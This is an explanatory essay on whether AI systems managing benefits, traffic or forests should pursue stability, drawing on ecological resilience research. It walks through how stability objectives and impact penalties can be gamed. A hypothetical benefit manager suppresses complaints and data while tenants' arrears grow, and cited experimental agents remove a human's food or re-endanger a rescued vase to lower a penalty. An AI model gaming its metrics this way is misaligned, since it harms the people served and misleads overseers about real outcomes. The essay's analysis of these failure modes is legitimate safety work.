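# Should AI systems that manage social systems aim for stability or tolerate disturbance?

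## The question and the ecological ideas behind it

Governments, utilities and companies increasingly use artificial intelligence to help run payments, power grids, traffic, welfare benefits and public order. An AI manager is an AI system that sets or adjusts the rules, prices, payments or enforcement of a social system. Its designers have to give it a goal, which is often some form of steadiness, such as spending close to budget, prices that do not jump, or few complaints. A stability objective is a goal of this type, one that penalises departures of a measured quantity from a target or from its recent level. It is unclear whether years of calm under an AI manager leave an institution healthy or make it more likely to collapse when something large goes wrong. The worry comes mostly from ecology, where researchers have argued since the 1970s that people can ruin a forest, a fishery or a pasture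 by holding it steady.

An invented case makes the question concrete. A city hands the daily running of its housing-benefit office to an AI manager. The office pays part of the rent for 40,000 low-income households, most of them tenants of private landlords. Within legal limits, the manager chooses when to reassess each claim, how fast payments follow rents, which claims to check for fraud and who gets a small emergency grant. Every month the city scores it on how far spending strayed from budget and how many complaints came in:

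$$\text{score} = -(\text{spending} - \text{budget})^2 - \lambda \times \text{complaints}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight the city puts on complaints relative to money.

Suppose rents in one district suddenly rise by 10%. Under the old office, several thousand tenants would have asked for reassessment at once, spending would have overshot and the council would have argued about it. The AI manager spreads the reassessments over a year and sends small grants to the tenants most likely to complain. Spending barely moves and complaints stay low. But many tenants wait months for their payments to catch up and fall slightly into rent arrears, which neither number in the score includes.

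After five years of this, the office's record looks excellent. The city may finally have a competent benefit office, or arrears may have grown so large that one bad month, such as a failure of the payment system, would lead landlords to stop letting to tenants on benefit altogether. The record would be the same in both cases, so no one can tell from it which is true.

### From the balance of nature to nonequilibrium ecology

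Distrust of stability contradicts the old belief in a balance of nature, which Simberloff (2014), in *The “Balance of Nature”*, traces to the ancient Greeks. Herodotus thought the gods had made predators breed more slowly than their prey. Alfred Russel Wallace questioned the idea of a balance around 1855, asking in a notebook where it was when locusts devastated whole regions. In 1930 Charles Elton, a founder of animal ecology, denied that any balance existed, because the numbers of wild animals vary constantly and irregularly. By the 1960s most ecologists thought the idea irrelevant or a distraction. Simberloff objects that the phrase has too many meanings to explain anything.

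Nonequilibrium ecology replaced the idea of a balance of nature. It holds that recurring disturbance shapes ecosystems and that they do not rest at one balance point. The ecologist Steward Pickett and colleagues proposed "the flux of nature" as the new metaphor. Daniel Botkin presented this view to a wider public in his 1990 book *Discordant Harmonies* and in later essays. His examples include the giant sequoias of California, which can reproduce only after a storm or fire has opened a clearing. He also recalls the US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972, which set the goal of an "optimum sustainable population" for every species. The commission in charge of the law asked him what that meant. Its scientific advisers knew that the populations were always changing, but they had still explained the law to the commission in terms of a balance.

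Ecologists still use the idea of equilibrium, though. In dry African pastures, where erratic rainfall had seemed to control herd sizes, later work found that they still vary with the forage left in the dry season.

Two of Botkin's remarks also make it harder to apply the idea to social systems. First, he observes that people need constancy even if nature does not. Farms, cities and land titles stay where they are, and he writes that "it is our civilization that depends on constancy". Second, he doubts tipping points, arguing that a climate that has never been stable has no point from which to tip. Ecologists who make the brittleness argument rely on tipping points, because they hold that nature has several resting states, rather than none, and can fall from one into another. One can accept that everything fluctuates and still see no danger in damping the fluctuations, unless one also accepts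 that there are several states.

### Disturbance, thresholds and regime shifts

A disturbance is an event, such as a fire, a strike or a bankruptcy, that disrupts a system and releases or rearranges what has built up in it. White and Pickett (1985), in *Natural Disturbance and Patch Dynamics*, linked disturbance to a view of landscapes as patches that change over space and time, and included disturbances caused from inside the system as well as from outside it.

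Calling an event a disturbance does not imply that it is good or bad. *A Disturbance Primer for Urban Systems*, from the Baltimore Ecosystem Study research programme, holds that one must specify the system, its parts and their connections before calling an event a disturbance. It distinguishes a pulse, which is sharp and short, from a press, which sets up lasting new conditions. In the benefit office, a burst of reassessments is a pulse and a permanent cut in the benefit rate is a press. A disturbance regime is the pattern of such events over time and space, and it relates to a single event roughly as climate relates to weather.

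In the primer, changes in regulation, investment and policy can count as disturbances, and Baltimore's history shows that disturbances can have mixed effects. After a great fire, the city standardised its hose fittings and changed its building rules, and the state gave the city powers it had previously withheld. After the cholera epidemics of the late nineteenth century, the families who could afford it moved to higher ground, which began a century of segregation in the city.

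A threshold is a level beyond which a system moves to a different state and does not readily return. The large and lasting change that follows is a regime shift. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020), a review covering ecology, biology, society and infrastructure, describes a regime shift as a move from one set of self-reinforcing processes to another. The self-reinforcement makes the shift hard to reverse. If enough landlords in the invented city refuse benefit tenants, those tenants crowd into fewer flats, rents there rise, arrears grow and more landlords refuse. Restoring payments to their old level might not bring the landlords back. *Ecological resilience* (Allen, Garmestiani and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a thriving city that slides into a poverty trap, and notes that such changes are often plain once they have happened but hard to predict.

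A safe operating space is the range of conditions within which a system is unlikely to cross a known threshold. For a lake, this might be the range of phosphate loads below the level at which persistent algal blooms replace clear water. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, suggest measuring a lake's resilience as its distance from such critical levels, if these can be identified. Identifying them is hard for lakes and harder for cities.

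### Two kinds of resilience

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) distinguished two properties that his colleagues had been treating as one. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returned and the less it fluctuated, the more stable it was. He defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among its parts.

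Holling's best example is the spruce-fir forest of eastern Canada. Since the early 1700s it had suffered six outbreaks of the spruce budworm, an insect that devastates mature balsam fir. Between outbreaks the fir crowds out spruce and birch, and each outbreak kills enough fir for them to return. Budworm numbers swing so widely that the forest is highly unstable in Holling's terms. Yet it has lasted for centuries, and Holling argued that it lasted because of these swings.

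Holling later gave the two concepts the names still in use. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) defines engineering resilience as resistance to disturbance near a steady state and the speed of return to it. Ecological resilience is the size of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. Italy's 2003 blackout, which Liu and colleagues use as an illustration, is an example of engineering resilience. It stranded 30,000 rail passengers and grounded every flight in the country, but power and daily life began to return within hours.

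Holling pictures a system as a ball in a basin. The ball is the system's present state, and the basin represents the forces acting on it. Engineering resilience is how quickly the ball returns to the bottom, which it does faster when the sides are steep. Ecological resilience depends on the basin's width and the height of the lowest point on its rim. In the 1973 version, the basin is a bowl with a slice cut out of one side, and a ball that circles too high falls out through the gap. In the 1996 version, the basin changes over time, so that smaller and smaller pushes can send the ball into the next basin, until it moves there without a push.

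Holling cites an analysis of thirty years of survey data on every major forest insect in Canada, which suggests that steadiness goes with a small basin. Populations in harsh climates swung widely and came through extreme years, while those in mild climates held steadier and coped less well with extremes. But the analysis compares populations that evolved for a long time under different conditions. It does not show that reducing one particular population's swings will weaken it within a manager's working life.

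### Fast recovery in a shrinking basin

Ludwig and colleagues use a more everyday example, a raft with people walking about on it while someone slowly piles weight on top. The raft tilts at each step and rights itself. As the weight grows, the passengers can move less without tipping the raft over, and eventually it flips whatever they do. If the weight hung underneath, the raft would sink gradually and everyone would see it coming. The walking is a fast disturbance, and the weight is a slow variable that determines how much walking the raft can withstand.

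A little mathematics shows why quick recovery is poor evidence of safety. Let $x$ be how far the system is from its normal state, and let

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{b}\right)$$

Below $b$ the right-hand side is negative and the system returns to zero. Above $b$ it is positive and the system runs away, so $b$ is the threshold. For small $x$ the bracket is close to 1 and the displacement dies away at rate $k$, whatever $b$ happens to be. Engineering resilience is therefore $k$ and ecological resilience is $b$, and nothing in the equation ties one to the other. The time the system takes to recover from $x_0$ to some smaller $x_1$ is

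$$T = \frac{1}{k}\left[\ln\frac{x_0}{x_1} + \ln\frac{b - x_1}{b - x_0}\right]$$

and the second term matters only when the push comes near the threshold.

In the benefit office, let $x$ be the extra rent the average tenant owes after a mishap, in weeks of rent, with $k = 1$ per month. At the start, landlords tolerate ten extra weeks before they pull out, so $b = 10$. Years of slowly growing arrears reduce their patience, and $b$ falls to 2. The time for nine-tenths of the extra debt to clear is then as follows.

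| Size of mishap | Threshold at 10 weeks | Threshold at 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 weeks of rent | 2.31 months | 2.35 months |
| 1.9 weeks of rent | 2.5 months | 5.2 months |
| 3 weeks of rent | 2.6 months | no recovery |

Someone who watches only the small mishaps sees recovery slow by about 2 per cent while four-fifths of the safety margin disappears. The problem gets worse if the AI manager improves at its job. Its corrections are part of $k$, and doubling $k$ halves the recovery time for small mishaps, so the recorded recovery times get shorter while the basin shrinks.

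The equation assumes that $k$ and $b$ are independent, but in other models they are not. Ludwig and colleagues use a cubic equation for their first example of a system with a threshold. In a cubic such as $dx/dt = -x(b^2 - x^2)$, the return rate near zero is $b^2$, so halving the basin cuts the speed of recovery to a quarter, and slower recovery from even a small push is a warning. Which kind of model fits a given institution is an empirical matter. Both kinds support their general point that a long return time can mean a push has brought the system close to the edge, even if the system returns very fast from small displacements.

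The Lake Michigan trout fishery is a real case in which a steady catch gave no sign of a coming collapse. By Holling's account, the lake trout catch stayed around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then fell almost to nothing by the 1950s. The trigger seems to have been the sea lamprey, an invading parasite that was still scarce at the time. Holling thought something else would have triggered the collapse if the lamprey had not, because decades of fishing had already brought the stock close to it. The case supports the idea that steady output can hide a shrinking basin. It is weaker evidence that steadying a system shrinks the basin, since heavy fishing is what depleted the trout.

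### The African grassland

Holling's main example of that second idea is the semi-arid grassland of eastern and southern Africa. Two groups of grasses share it. One has deep roots and withstands both grazing and drought. The other puts its growth into leaves, which makes it more productive and more attractive to grazing animals, but also more likely to die in a drought.

Under natural conditions, herds of large herbivores arrive, graze intensely and move on. Between visits, the productive grasses spread if there is enough rain. When the herds return, they graze those grasses most heavily, which gives the deep-rooted group a temporary advantage. Neither group permanently displaces the other, so the land keeps some species that feed animals well and others that hold soil and water during drought. This is response diversity, meaning variety in how the parts of a system that do the same job react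 to a shock.

Then ranchers replace the wild herds with cattle, at a moderate and constant stocking level. The average grazing pressure need not be high, but the short periods of intense grazing end, and they were the only events that regularly set the productive grasses back. Those grasses now have the advantage every year, so the deep-rooted grasses dwindle and, without their protection, the soil holds less water. In the short run the pasture yields more, so a rancher who judges by output has good reason to continue.

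A drought that the old grassland would have survived kills the productive grasses. Too few other grasses remain to replace them, so woody shrubs take over. Removing the cattle may not help. In the grazing model of Ludwig and colleagues, grass and woody plants compete for the same land, and once woody plants dominate, they keep their advantage even after livestock numbers return to their former level. Ludwig and colleagues add that what looks permanent over a few years can turn out to be a very slow recovery over a longer period.

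*Stable production versus resilience*, an analysis of grazed savannas, also contends that land under good, steady management may be more open to severe degradation than land that has periodically been severely grazed. Holling's account rests on a modelling study he wrote with Walker, Ludwig and a fourth colleague, so his essay and the 1997 model are hardly independent evidence. The last step in the argument has the best separate support. A 17-year experiment on arid land in the western United States, which Holling describes, varied the intensity of grazing and showed that once trees were big and dense enough to take most of the soil moisture, ending grazing did not bring the grass back. Fire prevention had helped the trees establish themselves in some of these places. Holling also concedes that his sample of cases is biased and that some badly disturbed systems recover fully, mostly open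 ones that plants and animals can recolonise from outside.

Holling himself supplied the most interesting counterexample. Birds and mammals hold their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit, which takes ten times the metabolic energy that cold-blooded animals use, and they have done extremely well. According to figures Holling collected, cold-blooded land animals can survive a range of internal temperatures of about 40 degrees Celsius, cold-blooded water animals about 30 and warm-blooded animals about 20. Tight regulation therefore does go with a smaller margin in the part being regulated, but the whole animal gains because it can be active in heat and cold that would stop a lizard. It regulates its temperature through five overlapping mechanisms, from sweating to burning fuel, none of them very efficient alone. A fair case against AI managers has to allow that keeping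 one part of a system steady can give it more freedom elsewhere.

### The argument in premises

Applied to an AI manager, the ecological argument runs as follows.

1. The manager's objective rewards low variability in some measured quantity, such as monthly spending. This premise concerns AI, and it is false wherever designers reward something else.
2. The manager has the skill and the authority to lower that variability by suppressing disturbances, and it does so even where their causes remain. This also concerns AI. An office that ended the rent rises themselves would be a different case.
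3. Disturbances do useful work. They release what has built up, or they preserve parts that respond differently to shocks, as the grazing pulses preserved the deep-rooted grasses. This comes from ecology.
4. When the disturbances stop, that work stops too. A slow variable drifts, the measured quantity stays level and the basin shrinks. This comes from ecology as well, and warm-blooded animals show that the loss in one part need not sink the whole.
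5. Social institutions have slow variables and thresholds of the same kind. This premise carries the ecology over to society, and ecology cannot prove it. Tenants and landlords can see trouble coming, complain, bargain and vote, and grasses cannot.
6. The manager does not detect the shrinking basin, or detects it and does not act. This concerns AI. In the benefit office the score has no term for arrears, and small mishaps reveal little about large ones.
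7. Therefore the institution becomes brittle: it performs steadily under familiar conditions and collapses under larger or unfamiliar shocks. A brittle office can run for decades without failing. Collapse needs one thing more, a shock that the manager cannot suppress.

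## How an AI system comes to be rewarded for stability

The brittleness argument assumes an AI manager whose objective rewards low variability. Designers want results such as an office that keeps to its budget or a road with fewer accidents, and seldom set out to suppress disturbance. But they need a number that software can raise or lower. Four kinds of number are common, and each lets a manager score well while something else gets worse.

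### Four stability objectives

The benefit office's budget term is the simplest kind, squared distance from a target. With $x$ for monthly spending, $x^*$ for the budget and $E$ for the average over many months, the manager minimises

$$E[(x-x^*)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(x) + (E[x]-x^*)^2$$

The right-hand side separately measures how much spending varies and how far its average is from the budget. Suppose the budget is £20 million a month. An office that spends £21 million every month gets the same score as one that alternates between £19 million and £21 million. Underspending also counts the same whether it happened because rents fell or because eligible tenants gave up claiming.

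Another kind takes the average of something good and subtracts a multiple of its variance, much as investors trade return against risk:

$$E[y] - \rho\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

Let $y$ be the percentage of tenants whose benefit covers the rent they owe that month, and let $\rho$ be 0.5. Prompt reassessment covers 90 per cent of tenants on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so it scores 90 − 0.5 × 4² = 82. A slower policy covers 85 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 point, so it scores 85 − 0.5 × 1² = 84.5. The manager picks the slower policy, and in an average month 2,000 more households receive too little to cover their rent. An unusually good month also raises the variance, and so lowers the score, as much as an equally bad one.

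Designers can instead penalise change from one month to the next:

$$\sum_t (x_t - x_{t-1})^2$$

If a payment to a tenant has to rise by £60, raising it all at once incurs a penalty of $60^2 = 3{,}600$, while raising it in twelve monthly steps of £5 incurs a penalty of $12 \times 25 = 300$. Spreading a change over $n$ equal steps divides the penalty by $n$. The penalty doesn't include the tenant's shortfall, which is £55 in the first month, £50 in the second and so on, for a total of £330. Because this objective has no target, it also permits unlimited drift as long as the drift is slow.

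Finally, designers can count incidents or complaints. The count is the amount of trouble multiplied by the chance that someone reports it, so a manager can lower it by reducing either. If 400 tenants are in difficulty and a quarter of them complain, the city receives 100 complaints. If 800 are in difficulty and a tenth complain, it receives 80, which looks like progress. A longer complaint form would reduce the share of tenants who complain, and so would small grants to those most likely to do so.

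A short evaluation window makes all these omissions worse. The city could add a term for arrears, but it would first have to know that arrears were the slow variable to watch.

### Steady conduct and a steady world

People who ask for a stable AI system may mean that the system itself should behave predictably, or that it should keep the world around it calm. These goals usually conflict. Let $s$ be the extra spending that a rent shock would cause if the office did nothing unusual, and let $a$ be the manager's adjustment, so that spending departs from budget by $x = s + a$. Suppose the city penalises both the departure and the adjustment, through $x^2 + \kappa a^2$. The best adjustment and the departure it leaves are then

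$$a = -\frac{s}{1+\kappa}, \qquad x = \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,s$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the manager cancels every shock, and its decisions vary as much as the rents do. With $\kappa = 1$, half of each shock reaches the budget. With a very large $\kappa$, the manager doesn't change its rules, and the whole shock reaches the budget.

The brittleness argument applies to an AI manager that imposes calm on the social system it manages. A designer might also call a manager stable because it applies the same published rules every month, but the argument gives no reason to object to that.

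### Agents that learn to hold the world still

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. If the agent can suppress disturbances and doing so raises the reward, it will tend to learn to suppress them, even if nobody tells it to.

Some researchers have trained agents with no goal except a predictable world. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, gave their agents the reward

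$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the current situation and $p_{t-1}$ is a running estimate of how common each situation has been so far in the episode. Familiar situations pay well. If the estimate is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the reward becomes

$$-\frac{(s_t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\sigma - \text{constant}$$

This is again the squared distance from a target, but the target is now the recent average, so whatever has been usual becomes the goal. The penalty for a given departure also grows as conditions become calmer, quadrupling when $\sigma$ halves.

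The tasks came from games and simulated robotics. In Tetris, blocks pile up unless the player clears them, and a full board is unfamiliar to the agent. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing games, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In two versions of the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while the simulator threw objects at it.

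In most of these cases an agent is protecting itself, and the skills are useful. An agent rewarded for stability also doesn't have to avoid every disruption. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an agent with an added incentive to explore learned to look for doors whose positions changed between episodes. It accepted more surprise early on to reach a room where the enemies could not follow. An AI manager that planned far enough ahead might similarly accept an unpleasant month of reassessments to avoid a worse year, if its model of the office predicted that the first would prevent the second.

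Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, studied agents that see only part of their world. Such an agent can make its observations predictable by looking away. One of their environments has an empty room and a room with moving particles. The agent sees only the area around it and can permanently stop a nearby particle by tagging it. An agent that minimised surprise in its observations, as in SMiRL, often stayed in the empty room, while an agent rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them.

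The researchers' own method gave the agent a model of where the particles probably were, even when it could not see them. The reward was

$$r_t = -\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, \bar q\big)$$

where $q_t$ is the agent's present belief about the world, $\bar q$ is its average belief over the episode, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. Beliefs stay close to their average when the agent knows where things are and they stay there. This agent went looking for the particles and stopped them. In a Doom arena it turned steadily and shot the monsters, and in a three-dimensional room it approached a bouncing box and froze it. An agent trained on a related reward pinned the box against a wall, where it could still rattle back and forth.

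An AI manager in the benefit office could take either route. If it sees only spending and complaints, it can keep them predictable by no longer collecting awkward data. If it has a good model of its tenants, it has a reason to discourage them from moving house. Rhinehart and colleagues warned that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that without safeguards an agent might trap or destroy living things unless cooperation promised less uncertainty. They did not test this, and their agents had no other task, whereas a real manager also has to make payments.

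*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, from the same year, comes nearer to a public service. Transactive control steers energy use through prices. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the SMiRL reward to an agent's ordinary energy reward:

$$r_{\text{combined}} = r_{\text{energy}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{SMiRL}}$$

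A weight $\alpha$ of about 0.12 worked best. Simulated energy use became more consistent than with the energy reward alone, and the agent settled on a policy with a steadier final environment. The stability objective was meant partly to speed up learning, so such an objective can enter a system as a training aid even if nobody has decided that energy use should be steady.

Later researchers stopped treating surprise minimisation as a goal for all settings. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, found that neither minimising nor maximising entropy, a measure of unpredictability, produced intelligent behaviour in every environment. Their agent switches between the two depending on how much control it turns out to have over the entropy around it. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through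 Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) shows the problem in two small grids. Minimising surprise suits an agent that has to catch randomly moving butterflies, but in a static maze it leads the agent to stand still and never look for the exit. Researchers changed course because minimising surprise failed to teach useful skills in quiet environments. They did not examine whether the calmed environments became brittle, and a frozen particle could not show this because it has no slow variable that could drift.

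### When a safety penalty rewards interference

A manager can also acquire a stability objective from people who are trying to make it safe. An impact penalty charges an agent for changing its surroundings, so that a robot told to carry a box does not smash a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

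$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the world has departed from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight. A great deal depends on the baseline.

The obvious choice is the world as it was when the agent started. In a small simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. The researchers measured $d$ as the loss of reachable states:

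$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of all possible states, and in the simplest version $R(x;s)$ is 1 if state $s$ can still be reached from $x$ and 0 otherwise. Let $f$ be the share of states in which the sushi is uneaten. If we ignore the dish's exact position, the penalty is as follows.

| Baseline | The human eats the sushi | The agent takes the sushi off the belt |
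|---|---|---|
| The starting state | $f$ | 0 |
| The world if the agent had done nothing | 0 | 0 |

If an agent is penalized for possibilities lost since the start, it is penalized when a human eats a meal, even though it did not cause that loss. It can avoid the penalty by taking the food away. If the comparison is instead with what would have happened without the agent, the meal adds no penalty, because the human would have eaten anyway, and the agent gains nothing by intervening.

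The experiments confirmed this. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi, agents with this penalty and the starting-state baseline scored 0, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. Agents with the penalty and the inaction baseline scored close to 1. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found the same thing with a different measure of impact, the change in how well an agent could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. Only the agent with the starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person.

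In the benefit office, the starting state would be the caseload on the day the manager took over. Tenants move, have children and change jobs, and landlords sell their properties. Under a starting-state penalty, the manager would gain by slowing these changes, for instance by making it hard to transfer a claim to a new address.

The inaction baseline has a fault of its own, which researchers call offsetting. An agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it survives. The agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that one step:

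$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal $i$ after the action, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. With this stepwise baseline, and a forecast of delayed effects, their agent behaved well in all five of their test worlds.

A penalty that compares outcomes one step at a time can miss delayed harm. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty applies when the agent opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards, and by the next step a broken vase is already the default outcome. So the agent has no reason to turn back and shut the door. The paper also gives a formal test for interference. An agent has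 an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the safety term left, some policy beats the default course of action. They proved that their own safety term, which compares the agent with a default policy run from the start, passes this test in deterministic worlds, where each action has one certain result. The proof does not cover housing benefit, where the results of an action are uncertain.

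Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for anything that needs continuous control. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash; similarly, an office that does nothing pays no one. They suggest that experts could design a safe default policy by hand, though this is slow and sometimes impossible. They add that penalizing impact also discourages good effects unless someone specifies which effects are good, and that a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all where small actions have large effects.

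Research on side effects still typically penalises an agent for departures from a baseline, often one in which it takes no action, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). For agents built on language models, though, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most studies test for risky behaviour at the evaluation stage. Others put a guard around the finished model, such as one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Such a guard limits what the agent does but doesn't stop the rest of the world from changing.

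Even a perfect baseline would fix only the penalty. If the task reward $r$ is itself the city's score for flat spending, the manager still earns more reward by smoothing out every surge of claims.

### How the best fire policy changes with the reward

Forest fire is a good test of how much the choice of reward matters, because a manager can suppress the disturbance or leave it alone. *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) simulated part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon over 100 years. Each time lightning started a fire, a policy determined whether to fight it or let it burn. The policy was a decision tree based on whether rain or snow would soon end the fire, how much fuel had accumulated, how dry conditions were and how close the date was to either end of the fire season. Software adjusted 14 thresholds in the tree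 to suit whichever reward the researchers chose. Simulating one century could take seven hours, so the search used a faster approximation built from earlier runs.

The team wrote four rewards to represent different interests.

| Whose interests | What the reward emphasises | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Home owners | Few smoky days, and forest suited to hiking and camping | Suppress about 80% of fires |
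| Timber companies | Timber harvested, less the cost of firefighting | Let most fires burn |
| Politicians who do not pay for firefighting | Several public benefits, with ecological value deciding the result | Let most fires burn |
| All of these together | Unweighted sum of all costs and benefits | Let most fires burn |

Two of the terms in the reward are stability objectives of the kinds described above. The air-quality term subtracts points for every day of smoke, as a stand-in for complaints from homeowners, and on its own it favours putting out every fire. The ecological term penalises the squared distance from an official target for the forest's vegetation. It favours letting fires burn, because earlier suppression had left the forest with far more vegetation than the target and fire was a good way to remove it.

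So a stability objective does not always make a manager suppress disturbance. The ecological term allowed fire because it measured the slow variable directly, over a century, and compared it with a target other than the present state. If the designers had made the existing overgrown forest the target, the same formula would probably have favoured suppression, for the same reason that the agent in the restaurant took the sushi.

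The home owners' result is the more secure one. The team ran each optimised policy at least 50 times on the full simulator, and the optimised policy was clearly better than the alternatives only for the home owners. For the other rewards, 50 runs were too few to show which policy was best. The timber result is surprising, since one would expect loggers to want fires put out. In the simulator, harvests were often high after a fire because of how the harvesting rules interacted with the size, age and species of the trees.

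A narrower measure can rule out tolerating disturbance. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (2026) describes a system for assigning fire crews and reports its results in acres saved. In one simulated test, the system's assignments saved about 148,000 acres, or 4.3 per cent, compared with sending no crews. Acres saved is a sensible measure once someone has decided to fight a fire. But if it were used to decide whether to fight, it would count every burned acre as a loss, including those where a fire had usefully cleared the undergrowth.

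### What two cities report about their traffic systems

Shanghai and Beijing both use AI systems to set traffic lights, and both publish figures for success. Xinhua's July report *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) says that average speeds rose by 4.1 per cent at the more than 1,200 junctions Shanghai's system covers, 14.3 per cent on 15 major stretches of road and 12 per cent in five central areas. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, a similar system has run the lights at 62 junctions since June. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five software agents that coordinate, diagnose, optimise, control and evaluate in a closed loop. Average delay at the main junctions fell by more than 15 per cent. Outside peak hours, a round trip along Chaoyang Road, past 58 sets of lights, now involves seven or eight stops, down from 18 or 19.

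These targets concern average speed, delay and stops. None of them directly rewards low variability, and neither article gives the function that the software optimises. The two systems are therefore little evidence that AI managers receive stability objectives. They do smooth traffic, but to serve other goals. In both cities, upstream lights hold vehicles back and release them in batches so that a surge does not overload the next stretch of road.

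One case in Shanghai resembles the benefit office more closely. Traffic kept jamming near Changhai Hospital, and the system traced the jams to the hospital's full car park, which left cars queuing in the road. The traffic authorities then coordinated the lights at 20 junctions, and average speed rose by 13.2 per cent even though traffic grew by 14.9 per cent. Xinhua mentions no new parking, so the shortage of spaces may well remain. The newer version of the system can at least propose changes to lanes as well as signals.

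Beijing also uses complaints as a measure, though not yet for its AI traffic lights. Beijing Daily's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) reports that calls to the city hotline about traffic fell by 23 per cent after a conventional redesign of one junction. Accidents there also fell by 30 per cent, which makes the drop in calls much stronger evidence of a real improvement than it would have been alone.

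The published figures also describe ordinary days. In August, The Beijing News' commentary *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) welcomed the Chaoyang system but observed that it relies heavily on sensors and network links. The commentary called for a plan for people to take over quickly after an equipment failure, a network outage or extreme weather, to prevent widespread traffic chaos. A city could meet all its targets for speed, delay and stops without such a plan.

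## Fire suppression and the build-up of fuel

In the Deschutes simulation, fire was a good way to improve the forest because earlier suppression had left so much to burn. Foresters call this dead wood, brush, fallen needles and crowded young trees fuel. The best-known example of the brittleness argument is the claim that a century of putting out fires has made later fires worse by letting fuel, the slow variable, build up. This claim is well supported for some forests and doubtful for others, and the differences help show which human institutions the argument might fit.

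### How the United States came to fight every fire

At the start of the twentieth century, federal foresters disagreed about whether to use fire or keep it out. According to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*, the fires of August 1910 ended the debate. They burned millions of acres and killed over 90 people, including 78 firefighters trapped in the Northern Rockies. Congress doubled the Forest Service's budget the next year. In 1935 the service adopted its 10 A.M. Policy, which, according to PBS, required crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was first reported.

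The reasoning behind fire suppression was that every big fire starts small, so the way to prevent big fires was to "smash every fire while it was still ...", in the words of the historian Stephen Pyne, quoted by History News Network. This is correct for any single fire, but any trouble comes from putting out thousands of fires in the same forest.

According to the timeline in Montana Free Press' *The Forest Service and fire*, the retreat from this policy began in 1968, when the National Park Service let some natural fires burn. In 1972 the Forest Service adopted its first plan for managing fire in a wilderness, the Selway-Bitterroot. Spending on suppression had by then risen for decades without reducing the damage, and in 1978 the Forest Service dropped the 10 A.M. Policy. But crews kept putting out nearly every fire. *The fire suppression bias*, a summary of recent research for general readers,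 reports that the Forest Service stops nearly 99 per cent of fires before they reach 300 acres.

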